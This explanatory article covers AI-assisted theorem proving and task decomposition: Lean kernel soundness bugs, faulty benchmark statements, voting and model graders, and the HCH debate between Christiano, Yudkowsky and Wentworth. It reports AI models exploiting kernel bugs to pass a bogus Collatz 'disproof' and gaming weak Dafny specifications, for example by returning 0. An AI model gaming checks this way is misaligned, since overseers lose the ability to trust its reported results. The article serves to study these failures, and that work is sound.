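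For proofs from an untrusted source, they therefore recommend comparator. It checks an exported copy of the finished proof, which metaprograms in the original file cannot alter. It also confirms that the proof establishes the required statement using only a short list of permitted axioms. The first defect did not affect comparator.

The second did. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you can start with any positive whole number and always reach 1 by repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The official kernel accepted the disproof. So did nanoda, an alternative Lean kernel written in Rust (Lean Kernel Arena, *Checker "nanoda"*). Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug on 28 July, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day. Its release notes confirm that the bug could be exploited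 even through comparator.

skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the account that Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, gave of the incident. The official kernel had left out a check. This was a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's logic. The independent kernel did make that check, but it had an unrelated bug of its own, and the proof exploited both. Nanoda's bug had been fixed about a week before the report about Lean's, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

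De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works as long as users keep both kernels up to date, because a bad proof then has to exploit two different bugs. The kernels must be independent, however. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developers had copied the relevant part of the design.

More fixes followed in August. The notes for version 4.33.0 list at least three more soundness bugs, one of which could also get past comparator. The notes for version 4.33.1 describe others, including one that OpenAI's internal models found. The table shows how the two safeguards performed against four of the defects.

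| Defect | Fixed | Effective against comparator? | Effective against nanoda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found with GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 July | No | Not reported |
| Used in the Collatz "disproof" | 28 July | Yes | Only older versions, through a separate bug |
| Faulty shortcut for comparing expressions, found by OpenAI's models | 21 August | Not reported | No |
| Faulty test for whether an expression is a proposition | 21 August | Not reported | Yes |

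No single safeguard caught everything, and the bug that Trail of Bits used for its bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was still present in Lean 4.33.1. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

A prover that writes ordinary tactics is unlikely to run into such a defect by accident. According to the postmortem, the Collatz proof had to send its faulty definition straight to the kernel, because the usual route through Lean would have caught the error. But a model that writes whole Lean files can also write metaprograms. De Moura expects more such cases. The security mailing list Openwall (2026) quotes him as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

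### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even a flawless kernel would have accepted DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof of the miniF2F problem `mathd_algebra_275`. The problem says that

(⁴√11)^(3x − 3) = 1/5

and asks for the value of (⁴√11)^(6x + 2). By hand, squaring the given equation yields (⁴√11)^(6x − 6) = 1/25. Multiplying both sides by (⁴√11)⁸, which is 11² = 121, gives the answer, 121/25.

The formal version writes the given equation like this:

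```lean
((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5
```

Nothing here makes the exponent 1/4 a real number, so Lean treats it as a division of natural numbers and rounds it down to 0. Then 11⁰ is 1, every power of 1 is 1, and the hypothesis becomes 1 = 1/5. Anything follows from a false hypothesis, so the theorem would be just as provable if it gave the answer as 7.

A theorem like this, whose hypotheses can never all hold, is called vacuous. A proof of it is valid but establishes nothing about the original problem. The theorem lacks statement faithfulness, which requires the formal statement to express what its author meant. Rute notes that DeepSeek's paper printed a proof of a misformalized miniF2F theorem, and that this had caused the company some embarrassment on social media.

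Faults can also make a problem easier without making it vacuous, for instance by leaving out half of the question. Others make it impossible. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give an example from ProverBench, a benchmark that DeepSeek released with its prover. The problem concerns whole-number solutions of

x² + y² − 1 = 4xy

and introduces u as an abbreviation for y − 2x. The formal version never says what u is, so it makes a claim about every whole number u, which is false. The original problem was wrong too, because it had swapped x and u in the solution formula.

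### How common are faulty statements?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on miniF2F, ProverBench and three other Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total counting their various versions. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the program proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the hypotheses contradict each other.

These numbers aren't error rates, because many of the versions overlap, so one fault can count several times, and a warning about a possible division by zero may be a false alarm. The checks also miss statements that are true and consistent but weaker than the original. When the group corrected some of the problems and retested provers, they found that faults can raise or lower scores.

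The two available counts of faulty PutnamBench statements come from people checking solutions, and neither covers the whole benchmark. Tsoukalas compared the 49 solutions from DeepSeek's 671B model with the informal problems and found two formal statements with small mistakes that made them much easier. DeepSeek's total fell to 47 after he corrected them, which is why both figures appear in the literature. Later that year, Logical Intelligence's Aleph corrected 15 faulty statements to solve them. Joseph Myers, another participant in the DeepSeek thread, wrote that in his experience an error rate of 10% would be pretty good for a benchmark whose creators hadn't formalized all the solutions.

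A high score limits how many of a benchmark's formal statements can be false, but not how many can be too easy. For example, Hilbert proved 242 of the 244 miniF2F test problems, so at most two of the statements it used can be false.

In *ProofGate*, presented at ICML 2026, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu checked both the proofs and the statements. They tried to audit all the published proofs of three leading provers, but could do so for only two. For the third, Goedel-Prover-V2, the "released proofs" for miniF2F contained only the problem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof.

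The other two provers had 635 published miniF2F proofs, and all of them passed the kernel-level check with no `sorry`. Eleven of the 197 proofs by Kimina-Prover-72B used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and trusts the result. A proof that uses it is only as reliable as Lean's compiler, which has had bugs that let people prove contradictions. All 438 DeepSeek proofs passed without relying on the compiler in this way. DeepSeek originally published 439, so this perfect result probably reflects the removal of the one known invalid proof.

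The audit found no invalid proofs, but the statements did much worse. An automatic score flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's miniF2F test problems as misaligned with their informal versions. If that rate covers all 217 solved problems, 33 were flagged. The score comes from a language model that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, which seems a crude way to detect a missing "positive" or an exponent of the wrong type. Yang and colleagues note that their figure is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate found by human experts in an earlier study, but two methods can agree on a total and still flag different problems. Even so, a few real faults among the 33 would matter on a benchmark where the best systems differ by one or two problems.

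### New definitions

Most miniF2F problems use only concepts that Mathlib already defines, such as numbers and functions. Research mathematics often needs new definitions, and the kernel accepts any well-formed definition, even if it doesn't capture the intended idea.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. It involves an infinite word, such as …abbabb…, that repeats with smallest period N. An early formal version defined "smallest" to mean that no number below N is a period. But 0 always satisfies the formal definition of a period, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, and the theorem was vacuous. According to the *DeepSeek-Prover V2* thread, DeepSeek's revised paper shows its model using contradictory hypotheses in a CombiBench problem from the 2011 olympiad shortlist,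 apparently the same one.

Such a mistake is easy to miss because the definition works for every case a person would think of. A definition in Mathlib has usually had many users, who would have noticed if the expected theorems failed. Someone has to test a new definition deliberately, for instance by proving basic facts about it or checking that at least one familiar object satisfies it. If an older definition of the same idea exists, one can also prove that the two are equivalent.

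### Where in the tree the mistake is

How much damage a wrong statement does depends on its position in the tree. Suppose the root should state that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a, but someone mistakenly formalizes it for natural numbers. The system then derives subgoals about natural numbers, proves them all and assembles a valid proof. Nothing below the root can correct the mistake, because the root is the system's only specification of what to prove.

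A mistake in a subgoal has much milder consequences. A subgoal that is too weak fails the assembly check, and a false one never gets a proof. If a misstated subgoal is true and passes the assembly check, the proof is still valid. A misstated lemma that is true but not used in any other proof remains in the file as a valid but useless result.

The same reasoning applies to definitions. An error in a definition can make the whole result meaningless only if the definition appears in the root statement, where it is effectively part of the root. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem defined many difficult objects, but the theorem itself mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. If they had defined a modular curve wrongly, the proof would either have failed or have been a valid proof by an unusual route. The error would still matter to anyone citing an intermediate theorem that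 mentions modular curves, because that theorem becomes a new root.

### Rare faults and strong selection

Even when such faults are rare, they can account for many of a system's successes, because a faulty problem is often much easier to "solve" than a sound one. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 1,000 problems have faults that make them trivial. A prover that solves those 10 and 5% of the rest solves about 60 in total, so about a sixth of its successes are spurious. If it solves 95% of the rest, the spurious share falls to about 1%. Faulty statements therefore distort results most on benchmarks that provers still find hard.

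The same goes for invalid proofs. Suppose one attempt in a million yields a correct proof and the checker accepts one wrong proof in 100,000. By the formula given earlier for imperfect checkers, about 90% of the accepted proofs are then wrong. The chance of a correct proof may be far lower for a famous open problem, so a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture was always more likely to expose a bug in the checker than to settle the conjecture.

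Training raises the false acceptance rate, because a model rewarded for an invalid proof becomes more likely to write another. One exploit may work on thousands of theorems, so the formula's assumption that errors are independent also fails.

Invalid proofs at least have straightforward remedies. A finished proof needs its final check only once, so a project can use comparator and two or three independent kernels. Training involves far more checks, and stricter ones slow it down. The commenter in Rute's thread still recommends the strictest possible checking during training, because the problem is harder to fix after the computation is done.

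A second kernel doesn't catch a wrong root statement, since it would accept the same valid proof. Someone has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, and check that it means what was intended. That is far less work than reading the proof, which for Fermat's Last Theorem would mean reading 13 million lines instead of one.

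## Does the method work when only part of a task can be checked?

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but every computer program needs its own specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. In verified software, the kernel checks the whole proof, but people still have to decide whether the specification describes the program they want.

### Proving that a program meets its specification

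*Goedel-Code-Prover* describes a Lean system from March 2026 in which one model with 8 billion parameters splits theorems and also proves the pieces. The system receives a program C, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its results. It has to prove that

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, C(x)) holds

One of the programs takes a list in which one number appears once and all the others twice, and returns the number that appears once. The system's proof has six lemmas and over 130 lines. In three of the lemmas, the system proves that the list contains such a number, that the program's search returns one, and that there can't be two. The program defines its own function for filtering lists, so Mathlib has no theorems about it, and the system had to prove even basic facts about the function.

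The assembly check accepts subgoals that are false or no easier than their parent. This system therefore adds two tests. The first tries each lemma on up to 1,000 random inputs and discards the whole decomposition if it finds a counterexample. The second counts the logical and program operators in each statement. If the theorem has d operators and the lemmas have a combined size of D, the decomposition scores

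1 − D/d

or zero if this is negative or if the decomposition fails an earlier check. D is close to the size of the largest lemma. In the list example, the theorem has 18 operators, and one proposed pair of lemmas has 7 and 8, so the pair scores at most 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56. The system uses the same score as a reward in training and to rank decompositions afterwards.

Hilbert splits a subgoal only after failing to prove it. This system does all its splitting first, always choosing the open lemma with the most operators. It starts proving when it has used up its splitting budget or another split would leave more than 32 open lemmas.

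The system proved 62.0% of 427 tasks from three benchmarks, while the best existing prover tested proved 23.8%. The paper acknowledges that their budgets weren't comparable. Tests that keep the model the same are more informative. On Verina's 189 tasks, gpt-oss-120b solved 20.1% by writing whole proofs and 44.9% with the system's splitting procedure, though the procedure probably used more computation.

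Random testing helped much more here than disproof did in the TLA+ experiment. It found a false lemma in 32% to 46% of runs, depending on the benchmark. Programs probably suit this kind of test better, because a computer can test a claim about lists on actual lists.

The system also tested the original theorems and found counterexamples to 47 of the 427. For 24 of these, GPT-5.2 had written the program and the researchers had checked it by hand. A counterexample shows that the program and the specification disagree, but not which one is wrong.

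The operator count measures difficulty only for programs. When the researchers applied it to human-written decompositions, 9 of 14 theorems about program correctness got a positive score, but none of 10 theorems from Mathlib did.

### Where the specification comes from

Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), adapts Hilbert's recursion to Lean tasks in which the system also has to write the program. An outer procedure manages the file, including the program and its definitions, and the recursive part receives only theorems and lemmas.

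One task was to join two arrays, a and b. The program is `a ++ b`, and the system split its correctness into three subgoals: the result has the right length, the entries of a keep their positions, and the entries of b follow them. Repairing whole proofs had failed on this task. In another task, the file still contained an unfinished program and a postcondition with a syntax error, so the recursive part never had a valid theorem to prove.

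Tan compared several versions on 26 tasks that the base model, GPT-5.3 Codex, had failed in an initial run.

| Version | Tasks solved | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs with up to five repairs | 12 | 159 |
| Shallow splitting, weak repair | 7 | 4,204 |
| Shallow splitting with repair | 14 | 4,945 |
| Recursive splitting, weak repair | 11 | 5,962 |
| Recursive splitting, larger budget | 15 | 8,775 |
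| Recursive splitting with repair and tools for subgoals | 17 | 3,194 |
| Recursive splitting with a model that redirects failed searches | 18 | 3,231 |

Good repair mattered more than splitting tasks more deeply. Shallow splitting with repair solved three more tasks than recursive splitting with little repair. The best version solved six more tasks than whole-proof repair but used 20 times as many model calls.

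The gains did not carry over to a larger codebase. Tan built a benchmark from a cryptography library used in the messaging app Signal and tried 30 of its tasks. Whole-proof repair solved three, or five with search and inspection tools. The recursive system solved two, but its run was incomplete.

Tan also trained models in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and rewarded them mainly when the verifier accepted a program. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.58. But when Tan read some of the programs, many exploited weak specifications. For a task about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned 0. For another, about the remaining area of a farm, the specification included a function that computes the answer, and the model simply called it.

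The verifier correctly accepted both programs. The problem was again statement faithfulness, and recursion wouldn't have helped, because splitting a weak specification only produces lemmas that establish that weak specification.

Tan used a language model to filter a wider collection of Dafny tasks for faithful specifications that don't give away the answer, and kept about half. After this filtering, the reward peaked at 0.25 and then fell to 0.10. A larger model, trained with up to four attempts per task and the verifier's error messages, improved its success rate on held-out tasks from 5% to 31%.

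Writing a good specification can also take a long time. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a recent theorem, in which a team of mathematicians spent a month translating just the statement of the key intermediate result into Lean.

### A million steps decided by vote

Many tasks have no verifier, but a system can still ask a model the same small question several times and check whether the answers agree. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. When earlier researchers asked models to write out all the moves, the success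 rate fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

MAKER makes separate model calls for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new positions. MAKER keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model is right with probability p and, in the worst case, always gives the same wrong answer when it errs. The right answer then wins with probability

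1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.999, taking a single vote per move gives almost no chance of getting every move right. Requiring a lead of two votes raises that chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a lead of three and gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, MAKER solved the whole puzzle without an error.

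Voting requires a much more accurate model than proof checking does. If the model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by three selects the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that percentage. A proof checker can identify a valid proof that appears once in a hundred attempts, but voting would discard it.

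Voting also fails if the samples share their mistakes. In two runs over 10,000 randomly chosen steps, Meyerson and colleagues found no step that gpt-4.1-mini got wrong both times. But in the full solution, one step needed 18 rounds of voting. To reduce shared errors, MAKER discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, and shorter ones about one time in a thousand. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) therefore classes MAKER's voting as random redundancy rather than a check that logically forces the answer.

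The puzzle is an unusually favourable case because its decomposition is known in advance. The steps are similar in difficulty, and when the prompt includes the strategy, each step has one right answer that a program can compare exactly. Meyerson and colleagues knew every right move, so they could also measure the model's error rate on a sample before choosing k. By contrast, two good sketches of an olympiad proof may share no subgoals, and exact voting would count them as disagreeing.

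Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not insight. In a preliminary extension, they also had models propose ways to split a multiplication of large numbers, vote on the proposals, and vote again on how to combine the results. They call the outcome promising but leave open whether there are important problems that models can't split into such small steps.

### Proofs that a model grades

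In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade full proofs written in ordinary language. Voting by exact match doesn't work for such proofs, because two correct ones rarely match. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score of 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians graded an initial set of proofs, and training rewarded the verifier for scores close to theirs.

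If a proof deserves a 0, the verifier earns this reward in full by scoring it 0, even if the errors it reports don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors are real. By the meta-verifier's scoring, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same.

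Shao and colleagues then used the verifier's scores to reward a model that writes proofs. They also rewarded the model for grading its own proofs accurately, because it tended to mark them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

For competition problems, the final model writes 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times. It then rewrites the best proofs using some of the reviews, stopping when a proof passes all 64 reviews or after 16 rounds. The system has no tree of subgoals, because each rewrite produces a whole proof.

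Human experts graded the highest-scoring proofs and counted five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as solved, enough for a gold medal. ByteDance's Lean-based system also solved five. On the 2024 Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Natural-language systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad, so models can evidently find strong proofs without a formal checker.

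These results are less useful for judging how far to trust the grader. Shao and colleagues report no false acceptance rate with them. All 20 problems with complete solutions, across the olympiad, the Putnam and a Chinese competition, had proofs that passed all 64 reviews. On the other four, the model typically identified the real flaws in its own proof, but four failures are far too few to estimate how often a wrong proof would pass.

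Sixty-four reviews of the same proof may share their mistakes, as the judges in Iyengar's analysis did, so the check may be less strict than it looks. If the verifier consistently misses the flaw in 1% of wrong proofs, those proofs pass no matter how many times it reviews them.

Extra reviews also raise the chance of rejecting a correct proof. If each review has an independent 1% chance of reporting an error that isn't there, a correct proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time. Requiring a proof to pass every review therefore works well only if the verifier rarely reports false errors, which the meta-verifier is meant to ensure.

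### Research manuscripts, partly formalized

Olympiad graders know that a problem has a solution and usually have one to compare with. Graders have neither advantage with the open problems in OpenAI's October 2026 release. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the 722 resulting manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Most results took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

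OpenAI says nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If so, the model found these proofs without an outside program to split the problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can replicate the results with the model. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars' worth of computation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

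About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could contain errors. On 7 October, a day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one proof, which left 719. It also revised 14 others to correct arguments, repair proofs or clarify conditions.

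These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release. The actual error rate could be higher, because readers had had only a day to look for mistakes, or lower, because some of the revisions may have been minor. It is unclear whether any of the 17 had a Lean proof. One wrong sign led to all three withdrawals, presumably because the manuscripts shared the argument, which suggests how an unchecked error spreads.

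Press accounts differ on how thoroughly the results had been checked. Engadget says that an advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI confirmed them. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed them, and that some had been verified more thoroughly than others. Techno-Science points out that even for the formalized results, Lean doesn't establish that a result is new or important.

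### Errors that repeated checking can't remove

These cases show that each kind of check requires different things from the model and misses different errors. The cases differ too much in task, model and budget to show how quickly reliability falls as the check weakens.

| Check | How often the model must be right | Errors that remain after many checks |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Rarely | A wrong specification or root statement |
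| Vote on each step | More often than it gives any one wrong answer | Mistakes that most samples share |
| Model grader | Rarely, if the grader is accurate enough | Flaws that the grader consistently misses |

With a proof checker, the remaining errors are in the statement and its definitions, where a person can look for them, whereas a vote or a model grader can leave errors anywhere in the work. MAKER's developers knew every correct move, so they could confirm that the system made no wrong ones. The olympiad proofs were short enough for experts to read in full. A result that rests on thousands of model-graded lemmas would be much less trustworthy without a known answer or a human reader.

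## Why might the result not carry over to open-ended tasks?

Paul Christiano's HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), which he described in 2016, is a tree of questions with no proof checker. In this setup, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he had the same machine to consult. When Hugh asks it something, he is in effect asking a copy of himself, who can ask further copies.

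The copies form a tree much like Hilbert's. When a copy can't answer a question directly, he splits it, passes the parts down, and combines the answers. Nobody can make perfect copies, so practical versions use a model trained to predict Hugh's answers. In a scheme called iterated amplification, Hugh answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model, and the next model learns to imitate the whole group. The hope is that many rounds would produce a model far more capable than Hugh that still acts as he would want. Christiano wrote that he didn't know whether HCH would be as capable as the model inside it, or whether it would keep reflecting Hugh's judgment.

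The scheme depends on the factored-cognition hypothesis, the idea that hard questions can be broken into small pieces of work. Ought (2018), a research organisation that set out to test this hypothesis, asks whether agents who each do a small piece can answer difficult questions without knowing the whole problem. Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, explain that each piece has to be self-contained, so that someone given part of a physics problem can solve that part without having seen the rest.

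### A flu plan without a kernel

Suppose a health ministry asks an HCH-like system how to protect older people from flu next winter. The system proposes vaccinating schoolchildren, because children pass the virus to their grandparents. It splits the case for this into four subquestions: how many infections in older people start with children, how well the vaccine works in children, how many parents will consent, and what the programme will cost.

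Lean can't check a proof without an exact statement of the theorem, but an open-ended goal like "protect older people" could mean preventing the most deaths, saving the most years of life, or keeping the most hospital beds free. The ministry presumably also cares about missed lessons and what else the money could buy. If two copies of Hugh interpret the goal differently, they may both do good work but solve different problems.

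Even if all four answers are right, they don't imply that the ministry should adopt the plan, because nobody has asked who will give the injections. If the school nurses are already busy with a measles campaign, the plan fails for a reason that isn't in the tree. In Lean, the assembly check would fail if a premise were missing, but here someone has to notice the omission.

The individual answers are also hard to check. A figure of 60% for parental consent might come from a survey, but parents may not do what they said they would when the form arrives. An expert reviewer will sometimes accept a wrong figure. Even on mathematics exercises, the language-model judges that Iyengar analysed accepted about half of the wrong answers.

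An answer may also depend on assumptions that are left out when it is passed up to the parent task. Suppose one copy of the model reports that the vaccine prevents half of all infections in children. The figure comes from children who had two doses, in a winter when the vaccine matched the circulating strain, but the ministry plans to give only one dose. A written report includes only the assumptions its author thought to mention, whereas a Lean theorem states all its hypotheses, and nobody can apply it without proving each one.

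A proved lemma holds in every later proof, but a frightening news story or the programme itself may make the consent figure out of date by autumn. Errors also compound when the plan combines several uncertain answers.

Finally, Hilbert can throw away thousands of failed proofs without making the theorem any harder to prove. If a ministry's campaign fails, the ministry loses a winter, and some parents will refuse next time. The ministry could test the plan in one town first, but that takes time, and other towns may respond differently.

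Splitting can still be useful, since people plan vaccination campaigns by dividing up the work. But the reason a proof can safely contain thousands of subgoals doesn't apply to the flu plan.

### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Goldhaber and Evans tested how well people can continue each other's work. Their 103 volunteers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. Then a new player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over. The website reliably and automatically checks final answers, but players had no reliable check on the steps leading to them.

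The players solved 4 of the 40 problems they started. The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because of a bug in a single line of code. Nobody found it in their ten minutes, so each player built on the mistake. One participant recalled finding ten pages of notes on some problems, which could take a whole turn to read. Players made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

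The low success rate is weak evidence against factored cognition. The players spent 48 hours in total, or 72 minutes per problem on average, and one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen problems had at most five players each. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay. A relay is also a chain in which every player can see the whole problem, whereas HCH splits a problem into parts that different copies solve separately.

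### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) ran an experiment closer to HCH, in which people evaluated an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step.

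Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence for it. At least four people judged every step. Ought combined their estimates by taking a percentile, such as the 25th, and passed the step if the result exceeded a threshold. A claim counted as true only if every step passed.

The table shows results for the claim alone (depth 0), with quotations (depth 1), and with subclaims and quotations (depth 2). Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data, so that at least 80% of accepted claims were true.

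| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Without evidence, the judges could only guess, so the steps evidently gave them useful information. But the depth-2 result depended heavily on the settings. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the same judgments led to accepting 9 of the 25 false claims (36%) and rejecting half of the true ones, for arguments with about four steps each. The experiment also couldn't show whether depth 2 was better than depth 1.

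Several of the errors resemble gaps in the flu plan. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. These didn't establish that the reviewer was glad about the political statement, and the excitement was actually about the film's artistic treatment of history. An assembly check would have exposed the gap, but the judges overlooked it, and the second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations.

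Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats" because they were immature, but they were in their twenties. The evidence for their age was scattered through the review, so the judge who saw only the quotations lacked the context to interpret them.

Ought suggested that larger trees, explanations in rebuttals and better-trained judges would help, but hadn't tested these changes.

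Language models have had similar trouble with accumulating errors, even when the decomposition was given. EleutherAI, a research group, tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic expressions. Working step by step, the model got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. Answering directly, it got 15%, 4% and 2%. Splitting helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell sharply with each extra level. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and MAKER has since completed a million steps by voting on each one. But the arithmetic and MAKER's task both have exact answers and a known way of splitting them, which the flu plan lacks.

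### Can trustworthy parts make an untrustworthy whole?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objection to Christiano's scheme would apply even if every piece of work were done competently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published his critique in 2018, with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky starts from John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole produces fluent Chinese. Yudkowsky argues that if the system can understand something the person inside doesn't, the person's good intentions don't automatically guide how the system uses that understanding.

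Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without computing all of them. Each worker in the tree starts with only arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and then stops working. Yudkowsky doesn't see how such workers could invent the method unless they were blindly running a program that none of them understood. They also couldn't tell whether it was being used for good or ill.

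A tree of honest workers might run a harmful search. For example, the flu system might ask one copy to vary the wording of a consent leaflet, another to estimate how many parents each version would persuade, and a third to keep the best. After thousands of rounds, the winning leaflet may work by frightening parents. Each copy did a reasonable job, but none checked whether the leaflet was fair. Yudkowsky describes a more dangerous version, in which the tree searches for whatever makes its members signal approval, and he expects the result to manipulate them.

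Christiano agrees that trustworthy agents can carry out untrustworthy optimization. He thinks the trouble comes from specific optimization pressures, so his plan is to start with weak agents that are free of them and combine these agents without introducing any. He says whether this is possible depends on how well cognitive work can be decomposed. He hopes to settle the question by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expect different results.

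Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how to detect hidden side effects. Suppose someone trains a system to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Running the program shows whether it solves cubes, but not whether it also does something else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. Yudkowsky thinks that perfectly imitating a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, but that only a dangerously powerful AI could do it. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible. He would rely on a more capable overseer with some insight into the weaker system's reasoning, and on methods for finding situations where that system is likely to behave badly. He says both are hard problems, and that he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if either proved impossible.

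### The infinite bureaucracy

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a different argument against HCH in 2022, in an essay he described as deliberately one-sided. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He argues that most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but their organisations still work badly because coordination is difficult. In his view, replacing them with well-meaning copies of one person wouldn't solve that problem.

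One of Wentworth's examples is a contract. The business owner knows what she wants and her lawyer knows the law, but a business owner who is also an expert in contract law would usually produce a better contract than the two of them together. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, and Wentworth sees no good general solution.

He also worries that a copy far down the tree might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the copies above may pass it on whether or not it is true. A huge tree would produce many such messages, and the most persuasive would be the most likely to reach the top.

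Defenders of HCH reply that copies of one person have no careers to protect, and that the tree could be far larger than any human organisation. If each copy can ask two subquestions, a tree 100 levels deep has about 2¹⁰⁰ members, which might make entirely new strategies possible. Wentworth answers that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He is more receptive to the argument that a company has to train each employee, while a carefully designed way of working has to be taught only once if every worker is the same model. If the scheme depends on such a way of working, he says, it should be central to the proposals, and researchers should test it on people.

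Wentworth thinks the relay experiment confirmed his view. A participant told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that when a relay succeeded, one person had usually ignored the notes and solved the whole problem. The published account is more mixed. Goldhaber and Evans report that in three relays on a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and reached the right answer.

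The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem gives each side some support. The agents all used the same model and had the same goal, yet the early attempts collapsed because they couldn't coordinate, which fits Wentworth's diagnosis. A shared graph of open statements then seems to have made the project workable, as his critics would expect of a better way of working. But the agents exchanged Lean statements, which mean the same thing to every reader and include all their hypotheses, whereas a ministry's departments would have to exchange reports, which may do neither.

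### Is it easier to judge an argument than to make one?

Judging work is often easier than producing it, and many defenders of these schemes rely on this. If people could judge answers they couldn't have found themselves, they could supervise systems more capable than they are. Proofs in Lean are an extreme case, because checking them takes computer time but no judgment.

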